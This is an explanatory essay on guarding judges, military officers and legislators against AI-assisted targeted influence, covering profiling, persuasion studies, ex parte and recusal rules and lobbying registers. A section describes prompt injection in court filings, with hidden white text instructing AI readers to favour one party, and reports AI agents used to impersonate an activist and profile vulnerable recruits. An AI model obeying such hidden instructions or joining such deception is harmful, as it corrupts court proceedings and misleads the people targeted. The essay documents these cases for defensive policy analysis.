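# Protecting Judges, Military Officers and Legislators from Targeted AI-Driven Influence

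## Kinds of influence on officials, and what AI changes

Many uses of public power need the consent of one particular person. A judge can block a government decree, a military officer can refuse to carry out an order, and in an evenly divided legislature a single member can defeat a bill. States have long used bribery laws, restrictions on private contact with judges, registers of lobbyists and background checks on officers to guard against improper outside influence on such people. Most of those rules date from a time when it took a team of skilled people to study an official closely and spend months trying to influence them, but AI systems can now do much of that work cheaply.

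An official is a judge, military officer, legislator or any other office-holder whose decision someone wants to sway. A gatekeeper is an official whose consent or refusal can decide whether the state uses a power. The sender is the person, firm or state that wants to sway the decision, even if a lobbyist, a fake social media account or an AI agent delivers the message. Targeted influence is an attempt to change a named official's decision by using information about that person. A letter that quotes a senator's speeches and mentions the factory where her father worked is probably targeted influence, while a television advertisement about a tax bill is not, even if she sees it.

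### Argument, inducement, deception and threat

A sender can try to influence an official in four ways. Argument gives reasons that bear on the decision itself. Inducement offers the official something of value, such as money, a job, a gift or a favour. Deception creates a false belief, either about the facts or about who is speaking. A threat is a warning of harm if the official makes a decision the sender does not want.

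A rough test for separating kinds of influence is whether they would still work if the official knew everything about the approach, including who paid for it. A sound argument would still persuade, while a deception would fail. A bribe or a threat might still work on the official, but the sender would usually need to hide it from everyone else.

Whether a kind of influence is legitimate depends on the office. A judge decides between parties on a record that both can see. An officer acts on lawful orders that come down a chain of command. A legislator represents people who are entitled to press for what they want.

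| | Judge | Military officer | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Legitimate in filings and hearings, where the other side can answer | Legitimate from superiors, subordinates and military lawyers | Legitimate from anyone, in public or in private |
| Inducement | Never legitimate | Only the service's own rewards, such as promotion | Bribes never; many countries allow campaign donations and deals between members |
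| Deception | Never legitimate | Never from the officer's own side; an enemy in war may use ruses | Never legitimate, though the law seldom punishes it |
| Threat | Never legitimate | Only lawful discipline for disobeying a lawful order | Only political threats, such as a promise to oppose the member at the next election |

Rules on influence are strictest for judges. A private letter to a judge about a pending case is improper even if every word is true, because the opposing party cannot reply. The same letter to a legislator is ordinary politics, and so is a voter's warning that she will lose her seat if she votes the wrong way. Any safeguard for legislators is therefore open to the objection that persuasion is part of democracy. The law of armed conflict permits ruses, so military officers have to rely on their own side's precautions for protection against an enemy's lies.

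### Three invented cases

Three invented officials show how these differences work in practice.

The judge sits alone in a trial court. Within six weeks she must rule on whether the government may revoke a television station's licence.

A colonel commands troops near a capital city. He expects to be ordered within days to clear demonstrators from the square outside parliament. He does not know what the order will say or whether it will be lawful.

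The senator has not said how she will vote on a bill that would let the interior ministry extend a state of emergency without parliament's approval. Her colleagues are evenly divided, and the vote is five months away.

A rival broadcaster that wants the licence revoked could have an AI system read all the judge's published opinions and write a brief around the kind of reasoning she tends to accept. If the broadcaster has a right to be heard in the case and files the brief in court, this is legitimate argument. If it also hints at a well-paid lecture series after the ruling, that is inducement. Someone who wants the square cleared could send the colonel a forged legal opinion, apparently from his own service's lawyers, saying that the order is lawful. An ally of the interior minister could let the senator know that he has her son's medical records. All four approaches rely on the same sort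 of research, so banning only the research would block the legitimate brief as well as the blackmail.

### Profiles, tailored messages and patience

The easiest change to document is that AI reduces the work of profiling, which means gathering scattered facts about a person into a file that someone can use to influence them. *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* (Walker, 2026) describes a small domestic example. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, used Anthropic's AI system Claude to build Caucus Pulse, a program that tracked House Democrats' public statements and social media posts. The staffer fed it tens of thousands of posts bought through the site X. Jeffries's office said that he had not known about the program, and that the staffer had run a short-lived experiment in a personal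 capacity without official resources. The material was public and the aim was better messaging, but one employee had been able to build a tool for monitoring a whole party's legislators.

States have used the same tools for covert work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company linked with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. A single operator used Claude to research 18 members of the European Parliament, along with prominent journalists, and to build a detailed personal file on each. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended users. The company also found that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

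It is less clear how far cheaper profiling widens the range of targets. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments pursue. Anthropic concluded, however, that lower costs make previously marginal targets worth hacking. If the same is true of influence, the risk rises most for officials like the judge in the licence case. Few senders could once have justified months of work on a trial judge, whereas a defence minister was always worth that effort to a foreign service.

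Once a sender has a file on a target, an AI system can turn it into any number of messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT draft emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts in business and finance to paid consultations with a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The users asked for each email to make the firm look legitimate, cite the recipient's public-sector background as proof of a perfect fit, offer bonuses and referral rewards while staying vague about the work, and quickly move the conversation to a video call. In one case, the user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile for the model to work from. The emails combined an inducement with deception about who was offering it. OpenAI found no sign that any recipient answered and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails.

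AI also makes it easier to deceive many people over a long period, whereas a human recruiter can keep up only so many false friendships at once. Anthropic found operators who saved their instructions in memory files so that an AI agent could continue the same mission across hundreds of sessions. In an operation Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, an agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI system was helping to write the replies.

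Another case is closer to the colonel's situation. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude over several days to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator had Claude build profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress or separation from their families, and offered payment for reports on the units. Neither case documents months of work on one official, but both document the parts that such work would need.

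Most of the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted drew little or no genuine engagement. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, leaves open whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality. This is somewhat reassuring for electorates but less so for officials, because analysts grade these campaigns mainly by how many platforms and communities the material reaches, while a message aimed at a judge only has to reach that judge.

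### The GoLaxy documents

The best-known evidence that a foreign company has used AI to help profile legislators comes from a set of leaked Chinese-language files. Brett Goldstein, a national security adviser at Vanderbilt University, received them from a colleague in April 2025 and studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages appeared to be internal documents of GoLaxy, a little-known company in Beijing. They describe a system that collects millions of data points from social platforms, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to run invented online personas, each tailored to a single target.

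According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the documents show GoLaxy had created profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The Record, but not Axios, reported that all 117 were Republicans. GoLaxy denied the claims. Goldstein said that after *The New York Times* asked the company for comment, he watched pages disappear from its website, including a section on its relationships with government.

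Axios could not verify the GoLaxy documents when it reported on them in 2025. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, have since released them as a public archive. It is still unclear whether GoLaxy could do everything its internal presentations described, since a company hoping to impress government clients has reason to exaggerate.

The documents indicate that GoLaxy used its personas in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. Neither news organisation reported that a persona, or anyone else acting for GoLaxy, had approached any of the 117 members. The leak is therefore evidence of preparation, but not of any attempt to change a vote in Congress.

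### What the persuasion experiments measured

The most careful evidence on AI's persuasive skill comes from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers later added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

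The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The AI systems outperformed members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters.

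The likely explanation is the number of factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were poor at spotting false ones. So a conversation that looks like argument can become deceptive without the listener noticing. Separate evidence addresses whether personal data about the listener makes the persuasion stronger.

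The participants were all members of the public who had signed up for paid online studies. The experiments tested no judges, officers or legislators in their official roles, so any effect on officials is an inference. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Officials often know their subject well, and the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Many officials also have staff who check claims, and none has to spend 14 minutes chatting with a stranger. But officials read long documents for work, and the AI's advantage lay in length. A court's page limit may reduce that advantage roughly as the experimental limit did, though these studies did not test this.

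When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation today would probably do little to change the senator's vote in five months, but the colonel will decide before any such fading occurs. The study does not show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and an AI agent could keep those up at little expense.

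An official's opinions are an uncertain guide to how they will rule or vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two earlier experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems urged people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A senator who privately agrees but has not yet committed herself may therefore be an easier target than one who disagrees. This is a guess, because signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than casting a deciding vote.

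### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act at four points: the sender, the channel, the official and the decision procedure.

Some rules on senders require them to identify themselves, and others punish them for bribes, lies and threats. Such rules can be enforced against the rival broadcaster, which has a licence and money to lose, but they have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

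Rules on channels govern how messages may reach an official. A court can require everything about the licence case to come through public filings. The senator cannot close her inbox in the same way because her voters use it, even though fake constituents may use it too.

Safeguards that apply to the official include limits on gifts and outside income, security checks, and training in when to refuse an order. They work no matter who is trying to influence the official, but they put the burden on the person under pressure. A colonel who receives a forged legal opinion, for example, must know enough law to doubt it or be able to call a lawyer on a number he already trusts.

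The decision procedure determines how much a sender gains by influencing any one official, and changing it can protect officials even when no one notices the approach. If the court assigns cases at random and late, the broadcaster has less time to study the judge. If the order to clear the square needs a second officer's consent, deceiving the colonel is no longer enough to get it cleared.

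## Private communications with judges, and recusal

Two long-standing rules protect judges from improper influence. One bars private communications with a judge about a case. The other requires a judge to withdraw when there is good reason to doubt her impartiality. Both work only if someone knows about the influence, and AI gives senders new ways to hide it.

### What the rule on private communications forbids

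An ex parte communication is a message to a judge about a case, sent or spoken without the other side being able to see or answer it. Most American states base their rule on Rule 2.9 of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which the American Bar Association, a professional body for lawyers, wrote for states to adopt. A judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" such communications about a case before her or soon to be. The ban covers messages from anyone, including campaigners, victims' relatives and law professors. It also applies when nobody intended to communicate. Duncan (2017), in *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies*, recalls that as a federal appeals judge she shared a hotel lift with three lawyers who were discussing the questions they might face that day. She was about to hear their case, so she told the parties about the encounter at the start of court.

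The Judicial Conduct Reporter (2003) gives two reasons for the rule against private communications with judges: neither party should have better access to the judge than the other, and rulings should rest only on the record. An argument made in private may be mistaken or misleading, and the people best placed to show this never hear the argument. The parties should therefore be able to reply to anything that may sway the decision.

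The first version of the rule, in 1924, allowed private communications only where a law provided for them. According to Duncan, it was so rigid that many judges ignored it. The current rule has five exceptions. A judge may:

- deal with one side alone on scheduling, administration or an emergency, if this does not touch the substance of the case or give anyone an advantage, and she promptly tells the other side;
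- get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, if the parties know beforehand whom she is asking and about what, and can respond;
- consult court staff and other judges, if she tries to avoid facts outside the record and makes the decision herself;
- meet each side separately to seek a settlement, if the parties consent;
- hear one side alone where the law expressly allows it, as with a request for a search warrant.

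Rule 2.9 also forbids a judge to investigate the facts of a case herself. She may consider only the evidence the parties present and facts that a court can properly accept without proof. A comment added in 2007 extends this ban to electronic sources (American Judicature Society, 2012). The judge in the television licence case therefore cannot look up the station's owner online, even if the search would be quick and the result accurate.

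### When a message arrives anyway

A judge cannot stop people from writing to her. If she receives an improper message by accident, she must promptly tell the parties what it said and let them respond. In 2017, when Duncan's court was considering President Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries, an advocacy group sent thousands of emails to each judge. The court's technical staff built a filter, and the clerk notified all the parties.

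If a judge relies on such messages, a higher court can overturn the decision. Vermont's Supreme Court did so in *State v. Rice* (1984), after a sentencing judge admitted into evidence 22 petitions, signed by more than 500 people, calling for a harsher sentence.

Disclosure works well when the judge can recognise a message as an attempt to influence the case and the number of messages is manageable. AI threatens both conditions. A filter can catch thousands of copies of one email, but it would struggle with thousands of differently worded letters that appear to come from ordinary citizens. Telling the parties what each letter said could also take up much of a small court's time.

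Some states have loosened the duty to notify the parties. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* require only that the judge take "appropriate action". A comment in the Arizona Code of Judicial Conduct (2009) lets staff screen written messages without triggering that duty. Screening keeps the messages away from the judge, but the parties may never learn that someone tried to reach her.

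### Recusal and the Caperton case

Recusal is a judge's withdrawal from a case because of actual or apparent partiality. Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code requires a federal judge to withdraw from any case in which her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality, so nobody has to prove that she is biased. The statute also lists specific grounds, including personal bias, earlier work on the same dispute and a financial interest in the outcome.

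The Constitution also sets a minimum standard for recusal in state courts, which the US Supreme Court applied in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million to the mine owner Hugh Caperton and his companies in a suit against Massey. Before the appeal reached the state's highest court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on it. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused three requests from Caperton to withdraw from the case. The state court overturned the award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority.

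The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. The majority held that Blankenship's large role in electing him while the case was on its way to the court created a serious, objective risk of bias, though it did not find that he was actually biased. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 questions that the ruling left unanswered, such as how much spending is too much, and warned that it would encourage groundless accusations against judges. When the West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin, Massey won again.

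Caperton could argue for recusal because he knew who had paid to support Benjamin. If someone had supported Benjamin through hundreds of invented online personas, the risk of bias might have been just as great, but Caperton would have had little evidence to cite in his request.

Benjamin's three refusals also show a weakness in how courts apply the rule. In most American courts, the challenged judge rules on the challenge first. This is practical because she knows the facts and a party cannot stall the case simply by accusing her. But a judge who has been skilfully influenced is poorly placed to notice it, and one who does notice has to admit it publicly. Texas partly addresses this by requiring a trial judge who will not step aside to refer the request to another judge.

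The problem is greatest at the US Supreme Court. The code of conduct for federal judges does not cover the justices, who had no formal code of their own until November 2023. Their code addresses ex parte communications and recusal, but each justice still decides alone whether to withdraw. It created no body to receive complaints or impose penalties, although anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a lower federal judge. The only formal way to remove a justice is impeachment. Justice Elena Kagan suggested in 2024 that a committee of experienced lower-court judges could enforce the code. Bills to set up a complaints process have stalled in Congress.

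### Hidden text in court filings

A sender may be able to influence a judge without contacting her, by targeting the software that helps her read. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a document, often hidden from human readers, to steer an AI system that reads it. Before the first court cases involving prompt injection, the Louisiana judge Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether a court's software might read one document while the judge read another.

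The trick is possible because many programs extract all the text from a file, whatever its colour or size. An AI system then receives the document and its user's instructions as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction from the user.

The first known American ruling on hidden instructions to AI in court filings came in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a suit over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, 2026, after the court denied an earlier motion, he filed two documents containing tiny white text on a white background, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The hidden text told any AI system reading the documents to favour his position. The court noticed odd blank spaces, ordered him to explain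 himself and warned him about concealed text. He continued to hide text in later filings, but it consisted of jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

Judge Walter Spader compared the tactic to an ex parte communication, in a ruling quoted at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). He reasoned that Elliott had secretly addressed the people who decide the case, or the tools they rely on, where the other side could not respond. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that the attempt was wrong in itself. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people to check what AI tools produce, but it did not cover someone who corrupts what goes into those tools.

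Elliott told 404 Media, in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that he had been auditing the court. He argued that the hidden text did nothing if no AI system read his filing, and that the audit had succeeded if one did. That defence is weak because an audit needed only a harmless marker, and Elliott used his text to press for a result in his favour. Spader pointed out that Elliott could also have raised his concern in visible text.

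The comparison with an ex parte communication is useful but imperfect. Elliott's opponents received the same file as the judge and could have found the text by copying the file's contents into a plain text editor. The text was also aimed at any AI system the opponents might use, so it was partly an attempt to sabotage their work. Rule 2.9 also regulates judges, not litigants. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

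Spader imposed a mild sanction, requiring Elliott to file on paper from now on. The law firm Alston & Bird considers this enough to prevent a repeat because the tactic depends on digital files. Printing does remove white text, but Elliott reasonably objected that faint grey text could survive when clerks scan the pages.

Spader found his closest precedent in Brazil. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their client's claim, or about R$84,250, for filing a document that contained hidden text. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, explains that the text was meant to make an AI system produce a weak reply to the claim. The employer never appeared in court, so there was no reply to weaken, but the judge ruled that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document. Brazilian law normally leaves the punishment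 of lawyers to their professional body, but he held that this protection does not cover sabotaging the court.

Accounts differ on how the text was found. Sagin says the court found it by examining the file, while Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazil's labour judges draft rulings. Galileu also detected hidden text in a case in Bahia, where a labour court fined another lawyer, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*.

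Similar cases soon appeared in other Brazilian courts. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that a state court in Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800, and that an appeal judge refused to suspend the fines. In September the Supreme Court's technology office found hidden text in an appeal over a public-sector job. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted it and that two justices voted to fine him R$3,242. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he does not use AI to analyse cases. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that less than a week later Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a January 8 coup defendant's lawyer R$5,000 for the same tactic.

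Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça) oversees the courts' administration. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739*, from June 2026, proposed measures beyond fines for courts to prevent, detect and audit hidden commands.

The senders in these cases were all caught, and most used crude methods, so the cases don't show how many attempts succeed. When 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT produced one against him and, when asked, a statement that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one test of one system.

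### Is a question to a chatbot an ex parte communication?

Judges also consult AI systems. Spader disclosed that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision and had used an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. Whether Rule 2.9 covers such use is unsettled.

The rule on private communications with judges extends to "other communications" made outside the parties' presence. *AI & the courts*, interim guidance from the National Center for State Courts, warns that AI output could "arguably" count as outside information improperly entering the decision. A judge who relies on that output could also breach the ban on investigating facts.

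The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as a matter of competence and supervision. Under the guidance, a judge must understand the tool and check its work as she would check a law clerk's. The guidance does not mention Rule 2.9. This omission is consistent with the view that a chatbot is a research tool and that using one, like opening a textbook, is not a communication, though the board did not explicitly adopt that view.

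The answer probably depends on what the judge asks. Suppose the judge in the licence case asks an AI assistant to find earlier rulings on revoking licences. That is legal research, and judges have always done it without telling the parties. If she instead asks it whether the station's owner has ties to an opposition party, she is investigating facts, which the rule forbids whatever tool she uses.

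Asking an AI assistant to summarize the filings is an intermediate case. The task resembles the work of a clerk, whom the rule allows a judge to consult, but an assistant connected to the web may add outside facts without being asked, which a clerk knows not to do. The most troubling use is asking the assistant which side should win. If the answer influences the judge at all, the parties have lost the chance to reply to an argument that may decide the case.

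The procedure in the rule's exception for expert advice would also work for AI. The judge could tell the parties which system she plans to use and what she will ask it, then let them respond to the answer before she rules. This would be excessive for a search of past cases, but reasonable whenever the answer might affect the outcome. Spader's disclosure was helpful, but it came in the decision, so no one could object before the ruling.

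### Material placed where one judge will see it

The hardest case for both rules is one in which nothing is addressed to the judge. Suppose the rival broadcaster in the licence case uses AI to profile the judge, then pays for an essay on broadcasting law in a journal she reads, written in the style of argument she favours. It has personas post about irresponsible broadcasters in an online group for graduates of her law school, and it buys advertisements aimed so narrowly that hardly anyone else will see them. Some of this material does not mention the case. Over six weeks she reads a dozen of these items and comes to feel that legal opinion is moving towards strict enforcement.

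Duncan's paper contains the nearest precedents. In one example, a law professor emails a judge a published article arguing that a lower court got a case wrong, and the judge is later assigned the appeal. Duncan advises the judge to disclose the article and let the parties respond. In another, a sentencing judge received letters and petitions demanding a harsh sentence, and a local newspaper ran an editorial demanding the same. He imposed a longer sentence than the government had requested, but acknowledged the communications and said on the record that he had relied only on the facts before him.

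Unlike the judges in the two examples, the judge in the licence case does not know that someone is trying to persuade a court. An essay in a journal probably does not count as a communication "made to the judge". Even if it does, she can notify the parties only if she recognises it as an approach. She is also supposed to consider only the record, but she cannot set aside an influence she has not noticed.

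Recusal fails for much the same reason. The judge does not know about the campaign, so she has no cause to withdraw, and the television station has no evidence on which to challenge her. If the campaign came to light after the ruling, the judgment could still be overturned despite her ignorance. In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld the reopening of a case because the judge was a trustee of a university with a stake in the outcome, even though he had forgotten about it. But a court might well find that reading a few essays and posts is no reason to doubt a judge's impartiality, since all judges read the news. Otherwise, any party could remove a judge it disliked by planting articles for the judge to read and then revealing that it had done so.

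Banning publicity about pending cases would restrict too much speech. In *Bridges v. California* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects public comment on the courts, and overturned contempt convictions over newspaper editorials and a union leader's telegram about pending cases.

The idea behind the ex parte rule suggests a narrower approach. The television station can read the journal essay and answer it in court or in print, although it may not know who paid for it, but it cannot answer an advertisement that only the judge sees. Such an advertisement is much closer to a private letter, even though the sender bought it on a public platform.

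A court could therefore order the parties to disclose any paid material about the dispute that they had aimed at the judge or her staff. It could punish concealment under the same inherent power that Spader used. Like other rules on senders, the order would deter the rival broadcaster more than it would deter a foreign government or an anonymous ally of one side.

The judge can also reduce her exposure by staying away from personalised feeds and online groups until she has ruled, much as courts routinely tell jurors to avoid news about a trial. She would still be free to read legal journals, and should be. Her best remaining protection is to give written reasons based on the parties' arguments, so that an appeal court can check whether those arguments support the result.

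## Public registers of lobbying and foreign influence

Unlike judges, legislators have to accept private approaches, so most democracies try to force disclosure of who is behind these approaches. Disclosure is meant to make them less dangerous by letting the public know who made them.

If the senator in the emergency-powers case knows that the interior ministry paid for a legal memo on the bill, she can read the memo more sceptically. The bill's critics can look for mistakes in it. Voters can take her contacts into account at the next election, which may discourage her from meeting people she would be embarrassed to name.

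Naming the sender may not be enough, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Students who were told this discounted the advice a little, but their advisers exaggerated more, and the guesses ended up further from the truth. Disclosure should work better in a legislature because a senator, unlike these students, can ask other people, provided that rivals and journalists read the register.

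### Disclosure by the lobbyist

The United States puts the duty to disclose on lobbyists. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of her time working for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is an oral or written communication with a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation or other government business. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation that lobbies for itself need not register if it spends $16,000 or less.

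Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, senior executive officials, and military officers ranked brigadier general or higher. The Act does not cover contacts with judges or with officers ranked colonel or below.

The Act also leaves out grassroots campaigns, in which a sender pays to get members of the public to contact their representatives. A company that used AI to find the senator's neighbours and persuade them to write to her would therefore have no lobbying contact to report, as long as it did not write to her itself. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a clause on paid grassroots campaigns from a reform bill, after opponents argued that it would burden the right to petition the government.

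Registered lobbyists report every quarter on their clients, their fees and the specific issues they raised. They must say which agency or chamber of Congress they lobbied, but not which member. If five firms lobbied the same undecided senator and nobody else, their reports would show only that they had lobbied the Senate.

Many reports are also too vague to be useful. In *Lobbying Report Compliance*, Cunningham (2025) read 20,883 reports on tax lobbying and scored each from zero to three. A report that mentioned only "tax issues" scored zero, while one that named a particular provision or tax issue scored three, which she counted as full compliance. Overall, 68.4% of the reports complied fully. The share fell from almost 90% in 2008 to under 50% in 2017, then recovered to about 60% by 2019.

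A report that named a large tax bill but not the provisions at stake scored only two. The 2017 low may therefore partly reflect the large tax bill Congress passed that year, although the decline began long before. The study covers only lobbying on tax, and it cannot show how many lobbyists never registered because it includes only those who filed a report.

Weak enforcement is a plausible cause of the vagueness. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $200,000 each and up to five years in prison. But federal prosecutors received 3,298 referrals about quarterly reports between 2013 and 2022, and 73% were still awaiting action in January 2023. Cunningham also describes a lobbying firm, the Carmen Group, that reported working on "Hurricane Katrina related recovery issues" when it was trying to get $130 million of a university's emergency loans forgiven. The firm later agreed to pay $125,000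 for missing and late filings, but the settlement did not mention its vague descriptions.

A language model could check each report on the day it arrives and flag any that names no bill or provision, a job that once required someone to read thousands of forms. Prosecutors would still have to act on the results.

### Disclosure by the official

The European Parliament puts more of the duty on its own members, largely because of a bribery scandal. In December 2022 Belgian police seized about €1.5 million in cash and arrested several people, including Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the Parliament, and Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member. Prosecutors suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid for influence. Kaili and both governments denied wrongdoing. Panzeri ran a human rights group, Fight Impunity, which was not on the EU's lobbying register.

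The European Parliament changed its rules in September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, with 52 abstentions, according to its publication *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Since November 2023, all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and representatives of non-EU countries. Previously, only members with certain roles had to do so, such as committee chairs and those who steer a bill through the Parliament.

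The reform also introduced a legislative footprint, a public record of the outside parties who contributed to or were consulted on a particular law. Members who draft the Parliament's reports and opinions must attach a declaration of the ideas and suggestions they received from outsiders. A footprint can add to a list of meetings, which shows who had access to a member, by showing who influenced the text.

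*MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, reports that members published more than 30,000 meetings in the first year of the new parliamentary term. That was about four times as many as in a similar period of the previous term. Most of the increase reflects the wider duty to report, so it does not show that lobbying itself grew.

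The records let outsiders see patterns that no single meeting would reveal. Seven large oil and gas companies and their declared networks held more than 1,000 meetings with members, at least half of them about climate. Some far-right and non-aligned members repeatedly met official representatives of China, Russia and Belarus.

Eighty-eight members, about one in eight, had not published a single meeting. Porche thinks they more likely failed to report meetings than held none. "Exchange of views" was among the most common descriptions of a meeting's subject. For about half of all meetings, members typed in the organisation's name instead of linking to its entry in the lobbying register, which made unregistered groups harder to spot. Penalties were weak, and members could still meet unregistered lobbyists.

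Members need to publish only scheduled meetings, which is the most important gap for AI-driven influence. An AI agent could correspond with a member for months without asking for a meeting. If the member used its suggestions in a report, she would have to declare them in the footprint, but under whatever name the agent had used. Publishing even a false name has some value, because a journalist or a real organisation of that name might notice it.

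### When openness can make decisions worse

Some economists argue that more transparency does not always help voters. The best-known formal version of this argument is Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). In his model, an expert of unknown ability receives private information and makes a decision for someone else, such as a voter. The expert wants only to appear able. If the voter can see the result but not the decision, the expert does best by using the information honestly. If the voter can also see the decision, the expert may ignore the information and do what able experts usually do. The voter then gets worse decisions and learns less about the expert's ability.

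The harm arises only if the expert cares a great deal about reputation and one of the possible decisions looks more like what an able person would choose, before anyone knows the result. Prat's model is about decisions rather than meetings with lobbyists, but a similar problem can arise if voters treat a meeting as a sign of corruption.

Suppose half of all senators are independent and half are beholden to an industry. An independent senator votes in the public interest 70% of the time if she hasn't met the industry's engineers, and 80% of the time if she has, because they know things she does not. A beholden senator does so 40% of the time in either case. If meetings are secret, the independent senators take them, and the Senate average is 60%. If meetings become public and voters punish anyone who holds one, the independent senators stay away and the average falls to 55%.

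Voters could still gain in the long run. If publicity exposed every beholden senator and voters replaced them with independent ones, the average would rise to 70%, even if nobody met the engineers. But if beholden senators moved their meetings to private dinners, voters would be left with the 55%. The harm depends on voters knowing that a meeting took place but not what anyone said, so a footprint that records suggestions should do less harm than a list of names.

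The European figures are more consistent with contacts moving off the record than with publicity deterring most members from meeting lobbyists, because members need not publish informal meetings and 88 reported no meetings at all.

### Who counts as a foreign sender

Several countries require people who work for foreign governments to register separately, because those governments have no votes or rights of representation in the country they want to influence. The oldest such law is the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, which Congress passed in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War. Australia adopted its Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme in 2018, and Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on July 1, 2025.

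A foreign principal is the foreign government, organisation or person for whom someone acts. The three countries define it very differently.

| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign principal | Any foreign government, party, company or other organisation, and most people abroad | Foreign governments and political organisations, and companies or people closely tied to them | Any foreign state or its governing party; a stricter tier names particular states and bodies they control |
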